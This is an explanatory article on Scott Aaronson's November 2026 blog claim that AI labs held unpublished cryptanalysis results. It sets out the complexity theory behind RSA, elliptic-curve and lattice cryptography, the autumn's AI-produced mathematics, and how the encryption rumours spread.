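# Scott Aaronson's November 2026 claim that AI labs held undisclosed cryptography breakthroughs

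## Scott Aaronson and the mathematics that encryption rests on

On 25 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories were holding one or more unpublished breakthroughs in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes and the mathematical problems they rely on. He cited unnamed sources in the post, titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

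Aaronson made the claim on his personal blog, which has no editor or referees, so its credibility depended largely on his own. He holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, where he was the founding director of the Quantum Information Center. He works on computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps a computer needs to solve a given kind of problem. He focuses on what a quantum computer (a machine that would calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits) could do faster than today's computers. He won the 2020 ACM Prize in Computing, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2026. From 2022 he spent two years working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI, one of the laboratories whose results were celebrated in the 25 November post.

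Newspapers and magazines have quoted Aaronson on quantum computing since at least 2007, often for a more cautious view of someone else's announcement. In his 30 November post, *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), he said he had been blogging for 21 years. Much of that writing explains technical news to outsiders. In spring 2026, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* explained a Caltech scheme for correcting errors in quantum computers more efficiently and a Google design that would let such a machine break a common kind of code with fewer resources than before. Google's team had published a proof that the design existed but withheld the design itself.

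In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Aaronson described GPT-5 helping him with a complexity proof in September 2025 after a few rounds of correction, though he thought it almost certainly could not yet write a whole research paper. Aaronson specializes in complexity theory rather than the design of codes, but his expertise is relevant because the security of public-key encryption depends on a question about complexity.

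### Problems that are easy in one direction

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets without meeting first. Each user has a public key, which anyone may use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it. The scheme works only if the public key is easy to compute from the private one and the reverse is very hard. Plus' *Post-quantum cryptography* compares the scheme to a padlock that anyone can snap shut. Digital signatures rely on the same asymmetry with the roles reversed, so that only the holder of the private key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. Aaronson's claim involves three families of mathematical problems.

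RSA, the oldest of the systems involved, rests on factoring. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised it in 1977. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product, which takes a computer an instant. Recovering the primes from a large enough product would take a conventional computer billions of years, by the estimate in NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the cryptographic standards for federal agencies). Checking an answer, on the other hand, is trivial. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted 130 digits on X with the words "divides RSA-260", a reference to one of a set of public challenge numbers, and a single division was enough to confirm it, as Scientific American reported in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*

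Lu's number had 862 binary digits, or bits. Later that month Stephen Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he had found using Anthropic's model Claude. Keys in use have about 2,048 bits or more. An anonymous tracking site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record, and the standard formula for the best published factoring method gives the same figure.

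Bitcoin and many other systems rely on ECDSA, a signature system that uses elliptic curves. These are curves with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The user takes a fixed starting point, adds it to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. Repeated doubling makes this quick, so a 256-bit secret number takes a few hundred additions. Nobody has published a comparably quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the secret number from the public point, a task called the discrete logarithm problem.

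The newest family uses lattices, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography's Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here's How It Will Work* (2022) describes as regular arrangements of dots in space. Finding the dot nearest a given spot is easy on a flat sheet, but no known method does it in a reasonable time in several hundred dimensions when the grid is described awkwardly. Lattice codes mostly use a version of this problem called *learning with errors*, or LWE. The person setting up the code writes down many linear equations that a secret list of whole numbers satisfies, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value, as a clock does at twelve, then adds a small random error to the right-hand side of each. School algebra would recover the list from the exact equations, but with the errors added, each step enlarges them until they swamp the answer.

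Plain LWE with 1,024 unknowns and as many equations needs a table of 1,048,576 coefficients. RingLWE gives the table a pattern in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above with one sign changed, so 1,024 numbers determine the whole table. ModuleLWE is a compromise in which the table is a small grid of such patterned blocks. A four-by-four grid with blocks of size 256 covers the same 1,024 unknowns and needs 4,096 numbers. The size of a block is the *degree*, n, and the number of blocks along a side is the *rank*, k.

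The pattern makes codes smaller and faster, but it also gives attackers something they can try to exploit. Cryptographers therefore distinguish *structured* lattices from *generic* ones. In his post of 30 November, Aaronson recalled asking people in 2022 why they would "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would have allowed them to use a less structured problem. He wrote that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

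Nobody has proved any of these problems hard. Even a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient solution, would not settle the matter, because factoring or LWE could still turn out to be easy. In *Every call*, his post of 27 November, Aaronson (2026) called P ≠ NP necessary but not sufficient for secure cryptography of this kind. Cryptographers instead have a long record of failed attacks. In the official standard for the main lattice system, Alagic, Dang and Moody write only that the system "is believed to be secure".

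### Why standards bodies turned to lattices

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an efficient way to solve both factoring and discrete logarithms on a quantum computer, which would break both RSA and ECDSA. His algorithm looks for a repeating cycle. When successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, for example, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length four. Half that length gives the exponent in 2^2 = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it, and a related cycle reveals the secret number behind an elliptic-curve key. (NIST describes a quantum computer as sifting through all possible factors at once, which is roughly the picture that the motto at the top of Aaronson's blog warns against.) Researchers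 knew of no similar pattern to exploit in lattice problems, and encryption based on them was fast enough for everyday use, so standards bodies turned to it.

The result is post-quantum cryptography, codes that run on ordinary computers and are meant to withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum ones. NIST opened its project in 2016, accepted 69 candidates that met its requirements, and let cryptographers around the world attack them for years. In August 2024 it released three standards. Two, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rest on ModuleLWE. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, which are not relevant here. Codes in which both sides already share a secret key were never the main worry, because quantum algorithms affect them much less, as the NIST mathematician Andrew Regenscheid (2026) noted in slides.

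ML-KEM is already in wide use. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the software that supports it. By 2035, NIST plans to remove from its standards the algorithms that a quantum computer could break, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The change is urgent because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, a threat that Regenscheid described in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*.

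### How running times grow

Complexity theorists rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. For factoring, n is the number of bits in the number being factored. For a structured lattice, n can be the degree.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^3. This is the usual standard for an efficient method. It runs in *exponential time* if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n. *Quasi-polynomial time* is slightly slower than polynomial time and far faster than exponential time. A typical example is n to the power log2 n, where log2 n is the number of times you halve n to reach 1, so the exponent rises slowly as n grows.

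If n is 1,024, which is 2^10, then n^3 is 2^30. Since log2 n is 10, the quasi-polynomial formula gives (2^10)^10, or 2^100. The exponential formula gives 2^1024.

| Running time | Formula | Steps at n = 1,024 | Steps at n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^30 | 2^33 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log2 n) | 2^100 | 2^121 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^1024 | 2^2048 |

A laptop can do 2^30 steps, about a billion, in seconds. A supercomputer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to do 2^100. No conceivable machine would finish 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

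Suppose everyone believes the best attack on a code with keys of length n takes 2^n steps, and somebody finds one that takes n^(log2 n). Theorists would consider this a major breakthrough. At n = 1,024, the number of steps falls by a factor of 2^924, to 2^100. Doubling n used to square the number of steps but now multiplies it by about two million, so the usual remedy of longer keys is much less effective. But someone using a key of length 1,024 is no worse off in practice, because 2^100 steps are still out of reach.

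(Factoring on ordinary computers sits in between. If the work doubled with every extra bit, going from 896 bits to 2,048 would multiply it by 2^1152. The 35 billion of the published estimate is about 2^35. RSA keys are long partly for this reason.)

Formulas of this kind also leave out constant factors. Theorists drop them because they make no difference once n is large enough, but a real key has one particular size. If the quasi-polynomial attack has a constant factor of 2^1000, it takes 2^1100 steps at n = 1,024, which is more than the exponential attack it was supposed to beat. At n = 2,048, it takes fewer steps than the exponential attack by a factor of 2^927. Only the comparison at the key size in use matters for the security of anyone's data. Constants in the exponent have an even larger effect: n^(3 log2 n) is 2^300 at n = 1,024, compared with 2^100 without the 3. Even a polynomial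 attack can be impractical, since n^100 is a polynomial and equals 2^1000 at the same size.

The numbers in that example are more realistic than they look. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed Anthropic's new quasi-polynomial lattice algorithm in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It judged that using the algorithm against the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a scale it called "galactic".

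ML-KEM comes in three strengths. As CIRG pointed out, the stronger versions add blocks (a higher rank k) but keep the degree n at 256. An attack that improves as n grows therefore gains no advantage from the added blocks.

### Theoretical and practical breaks

A *theoretical break* is a proof that the problem behind a code is easier than believed, without an attack that anyone could run today. A *practical break* is an attack that recovers real keys or messages with existing equipment. Aaronson made much the same distinction on 27 November, when he separated "theoretical cryptanalysis" from imminent danger to systems in use.

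Shor's algorithm is the standard example of a theoretical break. It runs in polynomial time without absurdly large constants, but no existing quantum computer can run it on the numbers used in encryption. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) wrote in *Cryptopocalypse* that RSA is still in use 32 years after the algorithm was published, and that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. (The tracking site puts the record at 21.) Recht takes this as grounds for calm and doubts that useful quantum computers are near. NIST nevertheless wants the old codes gone by 2035, partly because a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to get from a standard into the products people use.

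Some results are harder to classify as practical or theoretical. The 896-bit factorisation ran on real hardware, but it factored a challenge number and did not advance the theory of factoring. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a technique that works in practice against 1,024-bit RSA keys, a size already out of favour, but only lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

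A theoretical break can also become practical as people improve the method. Google's design from the spring reduced the computing resources needed to run Shor's algorithm against 256-bit elliptic curves without changing the algorithm's growth rate. Aaronson made the general point about lattices on 30 November, writing that constants "can be and very often are improved". Nobody can tell from the growth rate alone how far or how fast they will improve.

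## AI mathematics and rumours about encryption, October to 24 November 2026

In the seven weeks before Aaronson's post of 25 November, AI companies published solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the last ten days of that period, anonymous posts claimed that encryption had been broken too. None of the published results broke a code in use. On the day of Aaronson's post, *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (The Defiant, 2026) found no public confirmation that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The rumours were still believable, partly because several of the new results concerned which problems are hard, and partly because OpenAI had kept some of its results private for about two weeks before release.

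### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one of its models had produced. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied complete certificates for 42% of the 372 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is cheap enough for a company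 to try its model on almost any problem, including the ones behind encryption.

Aaronson described the release the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the released proof unreadable without AI help, and Aaronson thought that almost none of the 372 proofs was yet understood by any human.

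The most promising item on Aaronson's list for code-breaking was a faster way to multiply whole numbers, since factoring programs multiply large numbers all the time. The old method took about n log n steps for numbers of n bits. Aaronson gave the new running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For 2,048-bit numbers, log2 n is 11, so the formula saves less than one step in four trillion, before counting the constant factors it leaves out.

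The release had nothing on cryptography. Aaronson noticed the gap at the time, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), and brought it up in his post of 25 November. The gap is only weak evidence that OpenAI held results back. The company may have left such problems off its list of 4,000, or the model may have failed at them, as it did at about nine in ten of the problems on the list. But readers who already suspected OpenAI of secrecy could take the gap as a hint.

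### Three conjectures about hardness and primes

On 26 October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published one of its own. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, such as n/2, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction.

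The new algorithms beat it, though not by much. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a draft tracker of the rumours, quotes MIT researchers who call them only "slightly subexponential". The exponent n/log2(log2 n), an illustration and not the published formula, shows how small such a gain can be. It eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but at n = 65,536 it is still a quarter of n, and the puzzle would take 2^16,384 steps.

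Anyone can rewrite factoring as a 3-SAT puzzle, because multiplication is a series of simple logical steps. But multiplying two 1,024-bit primes by the school method involves more than a million products of single bits, and each adds a variable to the puzzle. A slightly subexponential method for 3-SAT is useless at that size. The number field sieve, the best published way to factor on ordinary computers, was already subexponential, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it takes about 2^117 steps to factor a 2,048-bit number. The refutation therefore gave code-breakers nothing to use. But it showed that a hardness assumption that theorists had relied on for years could be false, and Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

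Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis followed on 20 November. Many reports called it a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a special case. The original hypothesis implies that prime numbers thin out with only small deviations from a known formula. The generalized version extends this to the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called AI's part in it "an amazing moment in the history of mathematics".

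Breaking an RSA key means finding the two primes that divide a particular number, and the theorem only concerns how many primes lie in a given range. Code-breakers also never had to wait for the proof, because anyone could run a factoring method that would be fast if the hypothesis were true and see whether it worked. According to America 2.0, results of this kind have mainly helped mathematicians prove how fast existing methods run.

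On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI published another later the same day. Aaronson explained both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result, conjectured by Leslie Valiant, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both involve many more products for larger tables. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make determinants quick to compute, and Valiant conjectured that permanents have no comparable shortcut, at least using only additions and multiplications.

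Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) operations, up to a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial, but sometimes only when n is large. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of one, Anthropic's bound overtakes n^3 only when n passes 2^27, about 134 million. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations, far more than either lower bound.

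A proof that a problem is hard doesn't help anyone break a code, and no code in use relies on the permanent. If anything, this proof was reassuring. When the physicist Daniel Harlow asked Aaronson whether it made him more confident that P ≠ NP, Aaronson raised his confidence back to 96%.

The timing of the two proofs also encouraged the rumours. According to BigGo Finance, OpenAI said it had obtained its result by 6 November, which means it kept a solution to a problem from the 1970s private for 17 days and released it only when a competitor published. Its Unique Games paper was dated 23 September, 13 days before the October release. By late November, it was therefore plausible that an AI company was holding back an important theorem.

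### Published work on breaking codes

AI had been useful in cryptanalysis before the autumn. In July an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a post-quantum signature system that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes the attack as halving the effective key size. For example, if the best earlier attack took 2^128 steps, the new one would take 2^64. HAWK was still a candidate, and NIST's contest exists to find such weaknesses.

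Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought it was an ideal time for a new public code-breaking capability to arrive because so many candidate systems were under review. Green thought this held unless AI undermined all the hard problems at once, or unless we live in "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which codes with a shared secret key work but public-key codes cannot.

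There are general reasons to expect AI to do well at breaking encryption. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on AI cryptanalysis, points out that a program can tell immediately whether a proposed key decrypts a message, whereas a biologist may wait months for an experiment. A model can therefore test many ideas and get a reliable result for each. The same paper reports that language models still stall on serious cryptanalysis unless researchers give them specially built tools and ways to keep track of what they have established.

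The best-known demonstration was the factoring record of 19 September, when the Anthropic engineer Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit challenge number, which has 270 decimal digits. (It is easily confused with RSA-270, an 895-bit number that also has 270 digits, which Eric Lu factored in November.) Weis used the number field sieve, which looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For example, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91, and the difference and sum of 10 and 3 are 7 and 13, the factors of 91.

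Most of the search splits into independent pieces, so extra processors speed it up. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the record to existing factoring software adapted for graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 years of computing on a single GPU. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, noted that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Claude helped coordinate the computing, but neither it nor Weis discovered a new algorithm.

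The result still matters for old keys. The tracking site estimates that a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder, so it would take about 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 chips. A 2,048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years. Both figures are rough because they ignore memory limits and the final stage of the calculation, which is harder to divide among machines.

Google DeepMind worked on 1,024-bit RSA keys more directly. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported on 9 November that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge signatures and factor keys of this size with less computation. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gave the reduction in computation as 3.5-fold and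 said one forgery required four billion queries. A 3.5-fold reduction can matter for a 1,024-bit key, which is already near the limit of what large computer clusters can attack, but it would only lower the 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit key to about 2^115.

A separate DeepMind paper, *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), describes an attempt to factor numbers with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network many image generators use. The method treats factoring as a search among possible answers, and the paper reports useful approximations at smaller scales. It still lists the number field sieve as the best method for ordinary computers and Weis's 896 bits as the public record.

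### The warning about crypto wallets

In October, the month before the rumours began, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, warned cryptocurrency owners about the safety of their wallets. A wallet holds the private keys that authorise payments. Anyone who worked out a private key from the matching public key could spend the owner's coins, and no bank could reverse the payment. Blockchains also permanently display many public keys, so an attacker could easily find targets.

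Drake's version became known as the "bunker mode" warning. A cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase called it "the very definition of FUD", according to a headline in The Defiant. FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt, and people in cryptocurrency use the term to accuse others of scaremongering. The criticism had some basis, because nobody had published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover elliptic-curve keys. But owners who waited for a published attack might act too late, since a thief with a working method would have every reason to keep it secret. The case for precautions therefore depended on how likely a secret breakthrough was, and outsiders had very little evidence about that.

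### The rumours of 15 to 24 November

Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, later reconstructed the order in which the anonymous claims appeared. The first, on 15 November, was about ECDSA, the signature system that Bitcoin uses. The second, on 20 November, the day of Anthropic's Riemann proof, was about RingLWE, one of the structured lattice problems. Of the four rumours, this rumour came closest to the lattice result that Anthropic published soon afterwards. A claim about polynomial-time factoring followed on 21 November, and Elon Musk later helped to spread it. By 24 November the rumour was that someone had proved P = NP.

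Other accounts also date the rumours to before Aaronson's post of 25 November, which made them famous. Andrew Curran, who follows AI companies closely, said on X that rumours of cryptography breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had been going around for about ten days, according to BigGo Finance, which published his remark on 26 November. America 2.0 traces the speculation further back, to posts on X in October about the new mathematical results, and found no named source for any of it.

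The four claims are mathematically quite different. No one has published a way to turn a fast factoring method into an attack on elliptic curves, and a lattice attack would give neither fast factoring nor an elliptic-curve attack. P = NP would imply attacks on all these systems, because a guessed private key is easy to check against the public one, though the attacks might be too slow to use. In nine days the rumour grew from one signature system to all of public-key cryptography. People inside the companies may have been leaking several separate results, or one vague story may have grown as people repeated it. The last step, to P = NP, looks more like the second explanation. That claim appeared a day after two companies had published evidence that, if anything, favoured P ≠ NP. On the day the claim appeared, Aaronson wrote that he was 96% confident of P ≠ NP.

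Curran also argued that if one of the companies had such an algorithm, the other very likely had it too, because their recent results had been similar. The two refutations in October and the two VP ≠ VNP proofs in November make this a reasonable guess. But the argument only extends a rumour about one company to the other, without adding evidence that either had found such an algorithm.

Axios then reported, citing more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions, that unreleased models at both companies were advancing rapidly and that many employees doubted the models could be released safely. Social media users asked whether a code-breaking discovery was the real reason for the secrecy. BigGo Finance described both the report and the speculation but gave no evidence connecting them.

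### Google's factoring papers as a possible source

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, had also heard the rumour that several large AI laboratories had broken mainstream encryption. On 25 November Google Research put six AI-written papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Guillemet said that the papers "didn't break anything" and were very likely the source of the rumour.

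杨 (2026) described the papers for the Chinese news site DoNews in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. Google's system Cogentic, which runs on the Gemini 4 model, wrote all 274 pages without help from human mathematicians. One paper gives a factoring method that makes random choices but never returns a wrong answer, and proves that its running time grows at the same kind of rate as that of the number field sieve. Programmers have relied on the sieve for decades, but its estimated speed depends on unproved assumptions. The previous best bound without such assumptions dated from 1992. A second paper gives the first proof that a factoring method without random choices can run in subexponential time.

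Neither result makes factoring faster in practice. The formula for the sieve's running time has a constant of about 1.92 in the exponent, and the corresponding constant for Cogentic's randomised method is 105. For a 2,048-bit key, the sieve would take an estimated 2^117 steps and Cogentic's method about 2^6,400. Trying every possible divisor would take at most 2^1,024 steps.

A third paper improves a bound for discrete logarithms, the kind of problem ECDSA relies on. The result applies to a different number system from ECDSA's, one that cryptographers abandoned after advances in 2014.

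Guillemet's explanation could account for some of the rumours. Someone who half understood an early description of these papers might have confused a proven subexponential bound for factoring with a polynomial-time algorithm, or the discrete-logarithm paper with an attack on Bitcoin's signatures. But the papers became public ten days after the first rumour, so word of them would have had to leak from Google, and the rumours Curran described were about OpenAI and Anthropic. The papers also contain nothing about RingLWE.

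## What Aaronson wrote between 24 and 27 November

The rumours of mid-November came from anonymous accounts. Between 24 and 27 November Aaronson supported part of them under his own name, in a blog comment and then in two posts. On 25 November he was sure the AI companies had found something but unsure what it was. On 27 November he said he had specific information about one result, which he said posed no imminent danger to encryption in use.

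### The comment of 24 November

At 5:17 p.m. Austin time on 24 November, Aaronson published a post about the two proofs that VP and VNP differ. It had nothing to do with encryption. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP might follow, but he had no idea whether it would come the next day or the next year. He also pointed readers to a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The three computer scientists who had posted the method the day before credited its main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson's wife had once spent about two years on the same problem.

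Late that evening he discussed the encryption rumours in the comments below the post. Aaronson later said that he had "refused to lie" when commenters asked him directly. He could also have left the questions unpublished, because under the comment rules he adopted in July 2024, he treats comments as private letters and publishes only a selection of them.

A BigGo Finance article published on 26 November probably draws on this exchange, because it attributes to Aaronson several remarks that are not in the text of his posts. According to the article, he had heard from several sources that OpenAI, Anthropic or both might have a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers, but he could not confirm the details. He added that such a method would not necessarily give an attacker the private keys behind Bitcoin's signatures. The article also reports that he had learned earlier that AI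 companies were quietly testing whether their internal models could break important cryptographic systems.

BigGo Finance is a weak source for Aaronson's exact words. It places the factoring remark in his 25 November post and credits him with observing that OpenAI's October release had nothing on cryptography, but neither appears in that post. It also gives the number of results in the October release as 376 instead of 372.

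The remark about testing, if accurate, gives little indication of whether the tests succeeded. Anthropic had published its attack on the HAWK signature system in July, so outsiders already knew that at least one company was using its models this way. But the remark would mean that people had been talking to Aaronson about AI and code-breaking for some time before he said anything in public.

### The post of 25 November

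The next post went up at about 1 p.m. on 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. Most of it describes a dinner at Aaronson's house the previous night, when he and his guests watched on their phones and a laptop as OpenAI and Anthropic uploaded new proofs. Two of OpenAI's papers settled old questions about the speed of basic calculations, one on multiplying two square tables of numbers and the other on the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies.

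Each paper proved a *lower bound*, a limit on how fast any algorithm can be. An *upper bound* comes from an algorithm that achieves a given speed. For example, multiplying two n-by-n tables by the school method takes about n^3 multiplications. In October, OpenAI published a method that takes about n^(9/4), and on 24 November it proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. At n = 1,024, ignoring constant factors, n^3 is about a billion and n^(9/4) is about six million.

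Cryptography came into the post through upper bounds, the only bounds of direct use to someone attacking a code. Aaronson expected more surprising algorithms to turn up along with all the lower bounds, and wrote that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He gave no date and cited no source. His forecast was based on recent results, on the reasoning that if AI keeps finding unexpected algorithms for problems that people have studied for decades, it will probably also find some for the problems behind codes.

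After saying that people had been "hounding" him about the subject, Aaronson made the claim that made the post famous. He wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the AI labs were "now sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". In the next sentence he wrote that he was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and would remain so until he could "see details or hear directly from someone at a lab".

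The rest of the post is excited in tone. Aaronson compared the wait for the next upload to the Israelites waiting at Mount Sinai, and he thought the past week was much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, a period when AI advances too fast for people to follow. The passage on cryptography is the most guarded part of the post. He assumed that a proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he learned otherwise, because both companies had repeatedly backed their results with proofs in Lean, but he had no such proof of a code-breaking result to look at.

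### What the "bombshells" sentence meant

Aaronson often gives his confidence as a number. The day before, he had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He gave no number for the bombshells, so "virtually certain" can only mean that he had very little doubt that at least one result existed.

"Multiple" sources means at least two, and Aaronson himself judged them reliable. He did not say whether they worked at an AI company, had read a paper, or had talked to someone who had. He also did not say whether they had reached their conclusions independently. If, as his next sentence suggests, he was still waiting to hear directly from someone at a lab, his sources were apparently at least one step removed from the people who had done the work.

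Aaronson named no company in the claim. He discussed OpenAI and Anthropic elsewhere in the post, so most readers would have taken "the AI labs" to mean those two, but he did not confirm this or say whether he was including Google. The plural "labs" also fits awkwardly with "one or more". One company might have had a single result, two might each have had the same result, as had just happened with VP ≠ VNP, or several might have had different results.

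"Sitting on" suggests concealment, but it can also describe a company that is still checking a proof. OpenAI had kept its VP ≠ VNP result private for 17 days without any sign that it considered the result dangerous. Aaronson did not say how long the companies had held the cryptographic results, or whether they planned to publish them.

He did not define "bombshell" either, but in the spring he had used the word in the title of a post about Caltech's error-correction scheme and Google's more efficient design for attacking elliptic curves. Neither result broke a code in use, since both depend on a quantum computer larger than any that exists. As he used the word, a bombshell could be a theoretical result that doesn't immediately make anyone's keys less safe.

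Most readers would not have known that, and the phrase "in that area" encouraged a more alarming interpretation. It followed a sentence about algorithms that will break deployed systems, so readers could reasonably conclude that the companies already had such algorithms, though "that area" could equally mean cryptanalysis in general. Aaronson clarified this two days later, after the claim had spread.

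A person can be nearly certain that something exists and still be unsure what it is. Suppose someone hears three stories about secret results and gives each a 70% chance of being true. If the stories are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so that person should be about 97% confident that at least one is true while still having real doubts about each. But if all three grew out of a single conversation, they are likely to be true or false together, and the chance that at least one is true stays close to 70%.

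Aaronson worried that the exact statements of the results had been "mangled in a game of Telephone", the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line. Statements about algorithms are especially easy to garble because a single word can change what they mean for security. For example, Shor's 1994 algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Without the words "on a quantum computer", that statement becomes the factoring rumour of November 2026. Similarly, repeating "quasi-polynomial" as "polynomial" can make an attack that nobody could run sound ready to use.

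### What he left out

Aaronson did not say on 25 November whether the results concerned factoring, elliptic curves, lattices or some other mathematical problem. He also did not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or whether anyone could carry it out in practice. He gave no advice about changing keys or moving money.

Aaronson was bluntest with readers whose main worry was their Bitcoin wallet. He told them to go elsewhere for rumours about whether ECDSA was broken, writing, "I don't have what you're looking for here." He may have meant that he knew nothing about a break in ECDSA, or that he had heard something and would not repeat it. Either way, bitcoin owners could not learn from the post whether their coins were safe. People still quoted him as an authority on the rumours, though he was refusing to act as one.

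Aaronson left out some details because he did not know them. But he had evidently heard more than he wrote down, since he worried that the details he had been given were garbled. He explained that he did not want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumours. This was a compromise, because he confirmed that something existed but withheld the stories about it, so readers could still attach his name to whichever story they had already heard.

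Aaronson said he had a second reason for saying little: he did not want cryptography to overshadow what he considered the larger event, the sudden solution of so many old problems in mathematics. He gave cryptography three paragraphs near the end of a long post.

### The factoring rumour

The story readers most often associated with Aaronson was that a company could factor large numbers in polynomial time. His 25 November post does not mention factoring or RSA. If BigGo Finance reported his remarks accurately, he had heard the factoring story from people he trusted but could not confirm it. So he was nearly certain that some result existed, but much less sure about other things, including the factoring story.

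About three hours after the post, The Defiant reported, fairly, that Aaronson had "qualified" the factoring rumours. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) said he rejected the rumour that a lab had a practical factoring method. That overstates his position, because he wrote on 27 November that he was "forced to take such rumors seriously". EconoTimes correctly noted that he had neither claimed to have seen the research nor alleged that either company had broken RSA.

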